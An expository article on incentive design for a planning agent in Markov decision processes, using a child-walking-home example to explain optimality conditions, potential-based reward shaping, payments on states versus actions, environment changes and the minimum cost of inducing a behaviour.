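# Optimal incentive design for an agent with known rewards, with and without an expert

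## The problem: a principal, an agent with known rewards, and perhaps an expert

Incentive design is the study of how one party, the principal, can influence the behaviour of another, the agent, by changing the rewards for it. The principal has a stake in what the agent does, but can only add rewards to those the agent already has, as governments do with subsidies, shops with discounts and teachers with gold stars. In the version of the problem considered here, the agent makes a sequence of choices, each affecting the choices open to it later, and the principal knows exactly how rewarding the agent finds every situation. The principal has to work out which rewards to add. It may also have to work out what behaviour to aim for, unless an expert has demonstrated it. An expert is someone who already acts, in the same surroundings, as the principal would like the agent to act.

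### A child walking home from school

Parents want their child to come home after school, but the child would rather be in the park. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) uses this as its test case, simulated on a grid of sixteen squares with a school, a park, a home and road on the rest. A version with five states is enough to show how everything works.

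| State | Where the child can go next | Child's reward (R) | Parent's reward (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Park or Road | 0 | 0 |
| Park | Park again, or Home | 2 per step | −1 per step |
| Road | Home | −1 | 0 |
| Home | End | 2 | 4 |
| End | nowhere | 0 | 0 |

A model of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that where the child goes next depends on the child's current location and action, not on the route so far. In the walk home every move succeeds, but an MDP can also include chance. For example, a child who sets out for the road might drift into the park one day in ten.

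Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a quarter. One reason to discount is impatience. Another is that discounting keeps totals finite, as Price and Boutilier (2011) explain in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*. This matters here because a child who never leaves the park collects a reward of 2 at every step for ever.

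A policy (π) assigns an action to every state. Only School and Park offer a choice, with two options each, so the child has four policies. They produce just three walks, because a child who takes the road never arrives in the park, and any plan for what to do there goes unused. Counting from School, the three walks are worth:

| Walk | To the child | To the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the park | 0 + ½·2 + ¼·2 + ⅛·2 + … = 2 | 0 − ½·1 − ¼·1 − ⅛·1 − … = −1 |
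| Park, then home | 0 + ½·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 | 0 − ½·1 + ¼·4 = 0.5 |
| Road home | 0 − ½·1 + ¼·2 = 0 | 0 + ½·0 + ¼·4 = 1 |

Left alone, the child goes to the park and stays there. The parent ranks the walks in the opposite order, but the gaps differ in size. If the child leaves the park after one step, the child loses 0.5 and the parent gains 1.5. If the child takes the road instead, the child loses another 1.5 and the parent gains only 0.5 more. In their simulation, Zhang and Parkes similarly set the parents' budget so that it could pay for a visit to the park followed by home, but rarely for a walk straight home.

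The totals in the table are values. The value V of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward from that state onward, and it obeys a recursion:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × (the expected V of the next state, when the agent takes the action π(s))

Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes any action a, whether or not the policy would choose it, and then follows the policy. V* and Q* are the best values the agent can reach under its own reward R. For the child, we can compute these values by working backwards. Home is worth 2, and the road is worth −1 + ½·2 = 0. In the park, leaving is worth 2 + ½·2 = 3, while staying forever is worth the V that solves V = 2 + ½V, which is 4. So V*(Park) is 4, and at School, going to the park is worth ½·4 = 2, while taking the road is worth 0.

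An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* in every state. The parent therefore faces two shortfalls. To the child, leaving the park is worth 1 less than staying, and setting out by road is worth 2 less than setting out for the park. The parent's values come from the same recursion with G in place of R, but they still use the child's policy because the child does the walking.

### Who moves first, and what the principal may offer

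The principal's instrument is an incentive function Δ, which attaches a bonus to each state or, in some versions, to each action in each state. The order of play is fixed:

1. The principal chooses Δ, within its limits, and commits to it.
2. The agent adopts a policy that maximises its value under R + Δ.
3. The principal collects the value, under G, of whatever policy the agent has adopted.

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem as a Stackelberg game, the standard model of a leader who moves first and a follower who responds. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) stresses that the principal commits to a rule for turning the agent's actions into payments, rather than to a single action as an ordinary Stackelberg leader does. Game theorists call this variant a reverse Stackelberg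 game.

Suppose the parent promises a bonus of 3 at Home. Home is now worth 5 to the child, so leaving the park is worth 2 + ½·5 = 4.5, more than the 4 from staying. From School, going to the park is worth ½·4.5 = 2.25 and taking the road is worth ½·(−1 + ½·5) = 0.75. So the child spends one step in the park and then walks home, and the parent's value rises from −1 to 0.5.

The promise has to be credible. If the parent could keep the money once the child was through the door, the child would foresee this and stay in the park. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) treat reliability as the only source of power for the principal, which they call the "interested party", because it cannot change the rules, forbid actions or levy fines.

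If the parent had promised 2 instead of 3, leaving and staying would both be worth 4, and the model would not determine which the child does. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that the agent breaks such ties in the principal's favour, and concede that this loses some generality. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) assumes that the agent picks whichever of its best options is worst for the principal. The 2008 school paper instead requires the induced action to beat every other by a small margin ε. A parent who wants to be sure should promise slightly more than 2.

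Limits on Δ also vary. Zhang and Parkes require every bonus to be nonnegative and cap the bonus in any one state. They also cap the expected payment, which is the discounted sum the principal expects to pay when the agent follows the induced policy. Ben-Porat and colleagues cap the posted budget, which is the sum of all bonuses offered, whether or not the agent collects them. If the principal promises a bonus of 3 at Home, the expected payment from School is ¼·3 = 0.75 and the posted budget is 3.

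### What the model assumes

*Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), a companion to the school paper, lists seven assumptions. Two keep the mathematics manageable by assuming that the states and actions are finite in number and that the agent's rewards are bounded. The other five are more substantive.

The agent can plan. Given R + Δ, it finds an optimal policy, however far ahead it has to look. Zhang and Parkes call this assumption fundamental, but they require only that the agent's behaviour eventually settle into that of a perfect planner. The child need not understand its own preferences or work through any recursion. Real agents may take a long time to settle, or may never quite do so. The sections on agents that are still learning and on agents that choose imperfectly drop the assumption.

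Incentives add to rewards, so a bonus of 3 at Home turns a reward of 2 into a reward of 5. In this model, the child doesn't resent the bribe and enjoys being home as much as before. Vasileiou and colleagues describe this additive form as standard in incentive and contract theory. The bonus and reward must share a unit, so the principal has to know how large the agent's rewards are as well as how the agent ranks its options. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a car buyer, who won't be swayed by a five-dollar discount.

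The agent's rewards last. A child who tires of the park next month is a different problem.

The agent responds only to the current Δ and does not misbehave now to get a better offer later. Zhang, Chen and Parkes regard this assumption as restrictive mainly when the principal is still learning what the agent wants, because each response then shapes the next offer. A parent who already knows R learns nothing about it from the child's misbehavior. The child could still hold out if it doubted the parent's commitment, so with known rewards the assumption depends heavily on the promise being credible.

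Finally, the principal can observe the agent's policy. This adds little when R is known, because the principal can already compute the policy, except where the agent's best options are tied.

Zhang and Parkes expect mild violations of the assumptions about planning, lasting rewards and future offers to do little harm. But they say they do not expect a principal to know the agent's rewards, R, and they present the known-reward case as an instructive one to solve first. That approach seems right, because it separates what incentives can achieve from what a principal can find out. If no bonus within the budget produces a behaviour when R is known, none will when R is a guess. The section on slightly wrong rewards discusses how badly a design fails if R is a little off.

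The setup also assumes, though the list of seven omits it, that the principal and agent agree about where actions lead. If the child wrongly believes that the park gate locks at four, the parent will base the calculations on a different walk from the one the child has in mind. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal who must infer the agent's mistaken model of the world before writing a suitable contract.

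### With an expert and without one

Two different problems fit the description so far, and they differ in what the principal brings to them.

In the first problem, the principal has a target policy and looks for the cheapest Δ that makes the agent strictly prefer it to every other policy. An expert's behavior can supply the target. For example, if an older sister walks home by the road every day, the parents can decide that the younger child should do the same. In the second problem, the principal has no target and must find the policy with the highest value under its own reward G, among those it can afford to induce. Dufton and Larson (2009), in *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, call the first problem direct policy teaching and the second value-based policy teaching.

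The same family can reach different answers in the two problems. If the parents have the sister as their model, they will pay whatever the road requires or, if they can't afford it, find that out and be left with nothing. If they have only G and a small budget, they may settle for the park and then home, which is worth 0.5 to them instead of 1 but requires much less of the child. The second problem is also much harder to solve computationally.

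An expert's example may not suit the agent. The sister may walk by the road because she likes it, and her behaviour reflects her own rewards. How large an incentive the younger child needs to copy her depends on the younger child's rewards.

The principal can only add to R, so it has to start from the preferences the agent already has. This is the main difference from apprenticeship learning, which Zhang and Parkes name as their inspiration. In apprenticeship learning, inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain a human expert's behaviour, and the designer then installs those rewards in a machine. The machine has no preferences of its own beforehand, so almost any reward function that reproduces the behaviour will work. Dufton and Larson point out that such methods assume complete control over the agent's reward.

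The literature on learning agents uses the word "expert" in another sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. In Price and Boutilier's work, the agent itself watches the expert, or "mentor". It sees which states the mentor passes through and learns from this which moves are possible and which unvisited states might be worth visiting. The mentor's goals may differ from the agent's, and the agent need not copy the mentor.

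An expert of this sort makes the agent better informed without changing what it wants, which can leave the principal worse off. Suppose a child has never noticed the park and walks home by the road every day, which is worth 0 to the child and 1 to its parents. One afternoon it sees its sister cut through the park on her way home. Now that the child knows about the park, it goes there too, but it stays, because staying is worth 2 to it. The parents' value falls from 1 to −1. Watching the sister would have changed nothing if the child had known the whole map from the start and planned perfectly. The assumptions above give the agent this knowledge and planning ability, so the relevant expert in what follows is the one the principal watches.

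### Where the problem comes from

Economists have studied principals and agents since the 1970s, and both terms come from their field, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes. Control theorists took up the same problem in the early 1980s under the name of incentive design. Economists worried mainly about missing information. An employer cannot see how hard an employee works (moral hazard), or does not know what the employee would accept (adverse selection). Observable actions and known rewards remove both difficulties, but a design problem remains because the agent acts over many steps. A bonus at Home also raises the value of the park, which leads there, so a parent who adds money in one place alters the child's choices in others.

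Monderer and Tennenholtz, in work first presented in 2003, studied a problem closer to this one, but for one-shot games with several players. In their opening example, two users each choose between a fast machine, worth 6 to a user who has it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a machine halves its worth to each user. An outsider who wants them to use different machines credibly promises to pay the first user 10 if both choose the fast machine, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast machine is now better for the first user, and the slow one for the second, whatever the other user does. They therefore choose different machines, and the outsider pays nothing.

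The trick needs two players because each promised bonus is due only in a case that the other player's choice rules out. With a single child there is no such case, so the child will give up some of its own reward only if it expects to collect bonuses worth at least as much.

Zhang and Parkes introduced the interested party to MDPs in 2008 and called the problem policy teaching. They presented it as the first step in a wider programme, environment design, in which money is only one of several ways to influence an agent. A principal might also replace a wall with a door or rearrange the links on a website. Zhang, Chen and Parkes generalised the programme the following year and distinguished it from mechanism design, the branch of economics in which a central authority gathers private information from the participants and then decides the outcome, whereas in environment design the agent still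 makes the decisions. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, also published in 2009 by Zhang, Parkes and Chen, returned to MDPs and to a target policy fixed in advance, and extended the method to targets that cover only part of the agent's behaviour. The same year, Dufton and Larson studied the case where many agents with different rewards face the same incentives, as visitors to a website do.

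Later researchers have mostly kept the model but asked different questions about it. Ben-Porat and colleagues use the 2008 set-up unchanged and look for special cases that a computer can solve quickly with a guarantee on the result. Their motivating example is a navigation app whose operator wants drivers to try less-used roads. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) connects the problem to AI alignment, with the designer of a reward function as the leader and the AI system that learns from it as the follower.

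## Which behaviours incentives can produce

With five states, a parent can work out by simple arithmetic that a bonus of 3 at Home gets the child out of the park and a bonus of 1 does not. With thousands of states and partly random moves, a principal needs a general test of whether a policy is the agent's best under a given set of rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives such a test. A principal who knows the agent's rewards and wants to change its behaviour can use the same test.

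### A test for optimality

A policy π is optimal exactly when its action has the highest Q in every state, with Q computed on the assumption that the agent follows π afterwards. Under this condition, the agent gains nothing by taking a different action once and then going back to following π. If no such single departure gains anything in any state, no series of departures does either, because the agent could drop the last one without loss, then the one before it, and so on.

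When rewards attach to states, Q(s, a) is R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. R(s) doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels when actions are compared, as Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows in a derivation for students. A policy π is therefore optimal only if, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under π's action as under any other.

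Matrices put all these comparisons in one line. Let P_π be a table with one row per state, giving the probabilities of each next state when the agent follows π, and let P_a be the same table for an agent that takes action a. The recursion for values is then V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

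(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

This is easiest to read from right to left. R lists the reward in each state. The inverse equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state, so multiplying it by R gives the value of each state. Multiplying by the first factor then gives the expected value of the next state under π minus the expected value of the next state under a.

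Suppose the parent wants the child to go to the park and leave after one step. Let p, r and h be the child's total rewards, including bonuses, in the Park, on the Road and at Home. Home is worth h and the Park is worth p + ½h. In the Park, the target action leads to Home and the other action leads back to the Park, so the inequality is h − (p + ½h) ≥ 0, or p ≤ ½h. The child's own rewards, p = 2 and h = 2, don't satisfy this. A bonus of 3 at Home raises h to 5, which does satisfy it, since 2 ≤ 2.5. At School, the inequality compares the Park with the Road and reduces to p ≥ r, which already holds. The policy is optimal exactly when r ≤ p ≤ ½h.

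Both conditions are linear in the rewards, and this is true in general. Once π, the transition probabilities and γ are fixed, everything to the left of R is a table of known numbers, and each inequality requires a weighted sum of rewards to be at least zero. The rewards that satisfy one inequality lie on one side of a flat surface in the space of possible rewards. Those that satisfy every inequality form a region with flat faces, which *Reward Compatibility* (2025) and other recent work on inverse reinforcement learning call the feasible set. If two sets of rewards lie in this region, so does any average of them.

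The region can also be described with few inequalities. An environment with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion policies, but 60 inequalities are enough to establish that one of them is optimal. The principal knows R and needs to find a Δ that moves R + Δ into the target policy's region. Linear programming is well suited to this search.

### Teachable policies and ties

A policy is teachable if some incentive within the principal's limits makes it optimal for the agent. Teachability therefore depends on those limits as well as on the agent. If the parent can offer a bonus of at most 1, and only at Home, the child will stay in the park. If the parent could also impose fines, a fine of slightly more than 1 for each step in the park would get the child home without a bonus.

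Because the inequalities allow equality, a reward of zero in every state satisfies them for every policy, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. An agent with that reward has no reason to prefer one action to another. A principal can produce the same indifference with bonuses alone. Suppose the parent adds 2 at School, 3 on the Road and 2 at every step after the walk has ended. Every state now pays the child 2 and every policy is worth 4. The parent's target is optimal, but so is every other policy, so the parent has spent a good deal of money without being able to predict what the child will do.

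Zhang and Parkes deal with this by replacing the zero on the right-hand side with the margin ε. In the Park the inequality becomes ½h − p ≥ ε, so the parent must promise at least 2 + 2ε at Home, and a bonus of 3 gives a margin of 0.5. This margin measures value one step ahead, so when the child chooses, the difference between the two options is only γ times the margin. Leaving at once is worth 4.5 and staying one more step before leaving is worth 4.25, a difference of 0.25.

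When π's action is strictly better than the alternatives in every state, π is the only optimal policy, as *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states for problems with a fixed last step. A principal could require only that π's action be better by more than zero, but then there would be no cheapest incentive. If the bonus must exceed 2, for example, then for any bonus that works, a slightly smaller one also works.

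### Bonuses that leave behaviour unchanged

Some bonuses do not change what a perfect planner does, however large the principal makes them. Designers of learning machines look for such bonuses when they want to give a learner hints along the way without changing the behaviour it eventually settles on. Giving these hints is called reward shaping.

Careless hints can change which behaviour is optimal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move until it reaches a goal worth 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal and nothing for moves away from it, a move forward followed by a move back earns 1 point in total, so the bicycle earns the most by circling forever. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around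 its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the trouble. The designer assigns any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. The proof is short. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

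Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Discounting shrinks the last remaining term to zero, which leaves a sum of −Φ(s₀). This sum depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's value from that state changes by the same amount and the policies keep their order. For the same reason, Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action a, so the best action doesn't change.

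Suppose the parent sets Φ to 4 at Home and 0 everywhere else. The child gains a bonus of ½·4 = 2 when it moves from the park to Home, then loses 4 when it moves from Home to End. Discounted by ½ to the moment the child leaves the park, that loss is 2, which cancels the bonus. Leaving the park is therefore still worth 3, and staying is still worth 4. Without the later loss, leaving would be worth 5.

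Paying the same amount at every step forever is also potential-based, with the same Φ in every state, so it doesn't change what a perfect planner does. But if the payments stop when the child gets home, they reward dawdling.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, any addition that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in some environment, though not necessarily in every one. For example, a bonus of 1 at Home is not potential-based, but it is too small to change the optimal policy here. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended the result by describing every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given environment.

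Shaping can still affect an agent that has not finished learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner who receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one who receives none but starts with different estimates of Q.

### Paying for states and paying for actions

So far the parent has rewarded the child for being in a particular place. Zhang and Parkes give an example with two states, where the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other. The target policy is always to stay, and no incentive for being in a state can produce it, however large.

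In an example with two rooms, A and B, the target policy is to stay in whichever room the agent is in. Under this policy, each room's value is its own reward, collected for ever. The agent strictly prefers to stay in A only if A is worth more than B, and to stay in B only if B is worth more than A. These conditions can't both hold, so the best a principal can do is make the rooms equally attractive, which leaves the agent indifferent between staying and moving. If the agent always starts in A and the principal doesn't care what it would have done in B, a bonus in A is enough.

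Payments on state-action pairs remove the obstacle. Zhang and Parkes suggest giving the same positive reward for each action that matches the target policy and zero for every other action. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 2 in either room, while moving once and then staying is worth ½·2 = 1.

This also works when the agent already has rewards of its own. The principal adds a payment c for the target action in every state. An agent that departs from the policy once loses exactly c, because it collects the payment again from the next step onward. The target policy is strictly optimal once c exceeds the most the agent could gain from a single departure under its own rewards. A principal who can pay for actions and has no spending limit can therefore induce any policy that names one action per state, although paying c in every state is crude and usually expensive.

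Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, set out a formula, due to Metelli and colleagues, that explains the difference between the two kinds of payment. A reward r makes π optimal if and only if it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (the expected V of the next state) − ζ(s, a)

where V can be any function of the state, and ζ is zero for the actions π takes and zero or more for all others. The first two terms are potential-based shaping, with Φ = −V, and have no effect on behaviour. All the steering comes from ζ, the penalty for departing from π. A principal who pays for actions can set each penalty separately. If r has to be the same for every action in a state, the penalty can come only from the difference in value between the places the actions lead to, and the formula turns back into Ng and Russell's condition. In the two rooms,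 the penalty for leaving A is γ times V(A) − V(B), the penalty for leaving B is γ times V(B) − V(A), and a principal who makes one positive makes the other negative.

Even payments on actions can't produce every behaviour, because the agent's best actions are determined state by state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, for any reward, the optimal policies are exactly those that choose only among the best actions in each state. So no reward makes a randomised policy the only optimal one. For example, a principal can't use such payments to make an agent strictly prefer to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because if that mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time. Nor can a principal reward an agent for "always going in the same direction" while leaving the direction open, because if always going left and always going right are both optimal,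 so is any mixture of left and right.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove similar limits for sets of acceptable policies and give efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. In their framework, some single policies cannot be induced either. This is compatible with the claim that payments on actions can induce any single policy, because they compare policies only by their value from the starting state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) includes an example of two policies that differ only in a state that neither reaches, so no reward can give them different starting values. The child's two policies for taking the road are such a pair, and a parent who cares only about the walk does not need to distinguish them. Ng and Russell's condition does distinguish them, because it applies in every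 state, visited or not.

### Changing the environment instead

In *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) argued that incentives are too inflexible to produce some behaviours. Their example is a two-by-two grid with a target in the lower right square. The agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, and without incentives it takes the shortest path to the target. The principal wants it to move clockwise instead, so from the lower left it should go up, right and then down, even though the target is the next square to the right.

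According to Rabinovich and colleagues, the rewards would have to rise along the route, or the agent would stop on the way. But then the target would have a higher reward than the upper-left square, so an agent in the lower left would step straight into the target. Ng and Russell's condition leads to the same conclusion if moves always succeed. The agent goes up from the lower left only if the upper-left square is worth at least as much as the target. It keeps going only if the upper right is worth at least as much as the upper left, and the target at least as much as the upper right. All three must then be worth the same, so the agent is indifferent, as it was in the two rooms.

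The objection is correct for rewards on states, which is where Rabinovich and colleagues direct it, but it does not hold for payments tied to actions. A large enough payment for going up from the lower left, right from the upper left and down from the upper right produces the circle, and Zhang and Parkes had described this remedy two years earlier. The example still matters to a principal who can see where the agent is but not what it did to get there, or who cannot pay for specific actions.

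Rabinovich and colleagues propose that the principal change how the environment responds to actions and leave the rewards alone. They compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The promise of sweets makes the child try harder but doesn't help with balance, so the parent fits safety wheels and gradually raises them. Payments on actions likewise don't teach an agent a skill it lacks. This problem doesn't arise in the model with a perfect planner, because the agent can already do whatever it decides to do.

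A simulation tested the idea on hilly ground, a grid of sixteen squares where climbing often fails and a walker may slip. The agent started with no plan and improved its policy in rounds. It needed four rounds to find the shortest path on its own and three with the principal's help. The principal then tried to make it avoid the central squares and keep to the edge, and the agent learned this longer route in four rounds. The changes to the ground amounted to a hole in the middle of the grid that would be hard to climb out of. The measure of cost combines changes to the environment with departures from the desired behaviour, and it came to 7.17 for the detour and 2.15 for the help with the shortest path. A perfect planner would return to the shortest path as soon as the hole was filled in.

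A similar change works in the school example. Suppose a park keeper sends lingering children out by the back gate, on to the road, half the time. Staying in the park as long as possible is then worth about 2.67 to the child, down from 4, while leaving promptly is still worth 3. So the child goes home after one step, and the parent pays nothing.

Here the principal changes only what follows the unwanted action, so the condition is still linear in the unknown probability. The child leaves if the keeper acts more than a third of the time. When the principal also changes what follows the wanted actions, the unknown probabilities also appear in the inverse matrix, so the problem is no longer linear. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) reports that changing transitions is much harder than changing rewards and sometimes cannot induce the target.

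Kudo and Akimoto (2024), in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, model changed transitions as a Stackelberg game. The principal also acts at every step, and the next state depends on both parties' actions. The agent faces an ordinary MDP with altered transition probabilities and need not know that anyone else is involved. In this version, the principal has no target policy and tries to maximise its own reward. In one example, the owner of a shopping site can rearrange the links between pages as well as offer bonuses.

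Such a game may have no solution that is best from every starting state, as Kudo and Akimoto show with an example much like the two rooms. The principal gains whenever the agent stays where it is, and the agent gains a little by moving. The principal can arrange for any action in one room to bring the agent a penalty and send it back to the other. If the penalty is large enough, the agent will stay in the other room for good. But the principal can keep the agent in only one of the rooms this way, and the better choice depends on where the agent starts.

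Their algorithm therefore searches for improvements to the principal's policy rather than for the best possible policy. In each round it works out how the agent would respond to a new policy for the principal, and adopts that policy only if the principal does at least as well from every state. The principal's value never falls from one round to the next, but the process can stop short of the best achievable result. Kudo and Akimoto can rule this out only for a principal who cares about nothing beyond the immediate reward.

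## What it costs to induce a behaviour

Paying the same amount for every correct step induces any target policy, but is wasteful. To get the child out of the park after one step, the parent would have to pay 0.5 at every step forever, for an expected payment of 1. A better design costs half as much, and no design that uses only bonuses can cost less.

### A lower bound on the expected payment

Suppose a non-negative incentive Δ makes the policy π optimal for the agent. The agent's value under R + Δ is then V^π + Pay(π), where V^π is the value of π under the agent's own rewards R, and Pay(π) is the expected payment when the agent follows π.

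The agent could also ignore the incentives and do what it did before. Its old policy is worth V* under R, and it brings in any bonuses that happen to lie on its path, Pay(old). Since π is optimal under R + Δ, it is worth at least as much as the old policy:

V^π(start) + Pay(π) ≥ V*(start) + Pay(old)

Bonuses are never negative, so Pay(old) is at least zero. Therefore

Pay(π) ≥ V*(start) − V^π(start)

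The right-hand side is what the agent gives up by following π. From School, the child's best walk is worth 2. The park followed by home is worth 1.5 to the child, so inducing that walk costs the parent at least 0.5. The road is worth 0, so inducing it costs at least 2.

The term Pay(old) shows how a bonus can be wasted. If the parent pays a bonus of 1 at the school gate, the child collects it on every walk, so the expected payment rises by 1 and the child's choice stays the same.

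Ben-Porat and colleagues use the same inequalities for problems without chance or discounting, and show that a budget of B can induce exactly those policies that cost the agent at most B. In one of their examples, the agent without incentives takes a path worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. Another path is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal, so it costs 1. The best path for the principal is worth 6 to the agent and 5 to the principal, so it costs 2. With a budget of 1, the principal can get at most 3.5.

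### Payments that reach the bound

To pay no more than the bound, the principal can compensate the agent for its loss in each state separately. Whenever the agent takes the target action π(s), the principal pays

V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s))

and it pays nothing for any other action. This compensating payment is what the agent loses by taking the target action once and then doing as it likes. If the target action is already the agent's best, the payment is zero.

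The definitions are enough to prove that this works. With a discount factor below 1, only one function V equals the value of the best action in every state when V is also used to value the next state. Without incentives, that function is V*, since V*(s) is the highest Q*(s, a). V* still has this property when the payments are added. An action other than π(s) earns no payment, so it is worth Q*(s, a), which is at most V*(s). The target action is worth Q*(s, π(s)) plus the payment, which equals V*(s). V* therefore gives the agent's best values with the payments too, and π is optimal because the target action achieves that value in every state.

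Under π, the agent's total from the start, including payments, is V*(start). Its own rewards account for V^π(start), so the payments must cost V*(start) − V^π(start), which equals the lower bound.

If the parent wants the child to go to the park and then home, the parent pays nothing at School, because the child already prefers the park. In the park, staying is worth 4 to the child and leaving is worth 3, so the parent pays 1 for leaving. The child leaves one step after School, so the expected payment is ½·1 = 0.5. If the parent wants the child to take the road instead, the parent pays 2 at School for that choice, so the expected payment is 2.

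Both designs leave the child indifferent between the target and its old habits. The section on slightly wrong rewards gives the cost of adding a margin in favour of the target.

Ben-Porat and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They define the "minimal implementation" of a policy as the bonus function with the smallest posted budget that makes the policy optimal, and they show that it leaves the agent exactly as well off as with no bonuses. We would expect this from the derivation above, since the bonuses only compensate the agent for its loss, though the paper calls it unintuitive at first glance. It also simplifies computation. Because V* stays the same in every state, the principal can set the payment in one state without recalculating what it has promised in later ones.

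One result minimises the expected payment, and the other, from Ben-Porat and colleagues, minimises the posted budget. Theirs applies to trees, where only one state leads to any given state, and to problems without chance. Compensating payments always give the lowest expected payment, but where paths merge they may not give the lowest posted budget. For example, suppose a child starts in one of ten classrooms, each equally likely, and loses 1 by going to the library instead of somewhere else. Compensating the child means offering 1 in every classroom, for a posted budget of 10. A single bonus of 2 in the library, one step later, has the same effect with a posted budget of only 2. The expected payment is 1 in both designs.

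### When the principal cannot pay for actions

Bonuses on states can also reach the bound, at least in the school example. A bonus of 2 at Home is just enough to make leaving the park worth as much as staying. The child gets home two steps after School, so the expected payment is ¼·2 = 0.5. A bonus of 4 on the Road makes the road worth −1 + 4 + ½·2 = 4, the same as the park, and costs ½·4 = 2. The parent couldn't get the child to take the road with a bonus at Home, however large, because a child who passes through the park would collect it too.

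These designs succeed because the child's old policy, staying in the park for ever, never reaches Home or the Road. In other cases, the agent collects part of the bonus even if it follows its old policy. In the two-room example with a discount factor of 0.5, suppose room B is worth 1 per step to the agent and room A is worth nothing. The agent starts in A, where the principal wants it to stay. Moving to B and staying there would give the agent a discounted total of 1, so the bound is 1. The principal can meet this bound by paying 0.5 each time the agent chooses to stay in A. If it can pay only for being in A, it must pay 1 per step, because the agent collects the first step's bonus whether it then stays or leaves. The discounted total is then 2, twice the bound.

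Economists know this problem from contracts in which the principal sees results but not effort. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the agent can do nothing at no cost, make some effort at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. The best result follows half the time from some effort and five times in six from hard work. Hard work costs the agent 2, so the bound is 2. But the cheapest contract that gets hard work pays 3 whenever the best result occurs, an expected payment of 2.5. If it paid slightly less, the agent would do better by making only some effort, which still earns the payment half the time. The agent keeps the extra 0.5 because the principal can't tell whether the best result came from hard work or from some effort and luck.

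### Three ways to measure the cost

So far the cost has been the expected payment. Researchers also use the posted budget and the distance between the old and new rewards. The distance is usually the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reward. The table gives each walk's minimum cost under each measure when the principal can set rewards for actions.

| Target | Expected payment | Posted budget | L2 distance |
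|---|---|---|---|
| Park, then home | 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Road home | 2 | 2 | 1.11 |

**Expected payment** suits a principal who pays only when the agent earns the money, and pays often enough for averages to matter. Examples are a parent paying out of a weekly wage and a shop that offers discounts to thousands of customers. Contract theorists minimise this quantity. It doesn't count promises in states the agent never reaches. The parent may want the child to take the road, and also to leave the park promptly if the child ever ends up there. The promise for leaving the park adds 1 to the posted budget but nothing to the expected payment.

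**Posted budget** suits a principal who has to set money aside for every promise in advance, as with a prize fund or a batch of printed vouchers. Even then it is a rough measure. No single walk collects both the bonus for the road and the bonus for leaving the park, so a fund that covers both is larger than necessary. The posted budget can also be too low if the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly. The payment of 0.5 for staying in room A counts once in the posted budget, but its expected cost is 1. Ben-Porat and colleagues avoid repeated payments by studying problems in which the agent passes each point at most once.

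*The Design of Optimal Dependency and Rewards* (2025) models a principal with a fixed budget and an agent who may perform a task once, twice or not at all. The principal has no use for leftover money, so it does best to promise the agent the whole budget for performing the task twice.

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* uses simulations of small random problems to compare an agent that understands its environment with one that has a mistaken model of it. The principal promised more to the mistaken agent but paid it less, because that agent expected to earn more than it did. The mistaken agent would therefore be more expensive for a principal whose budget caps promises, but less expensive if the budget caps payments.

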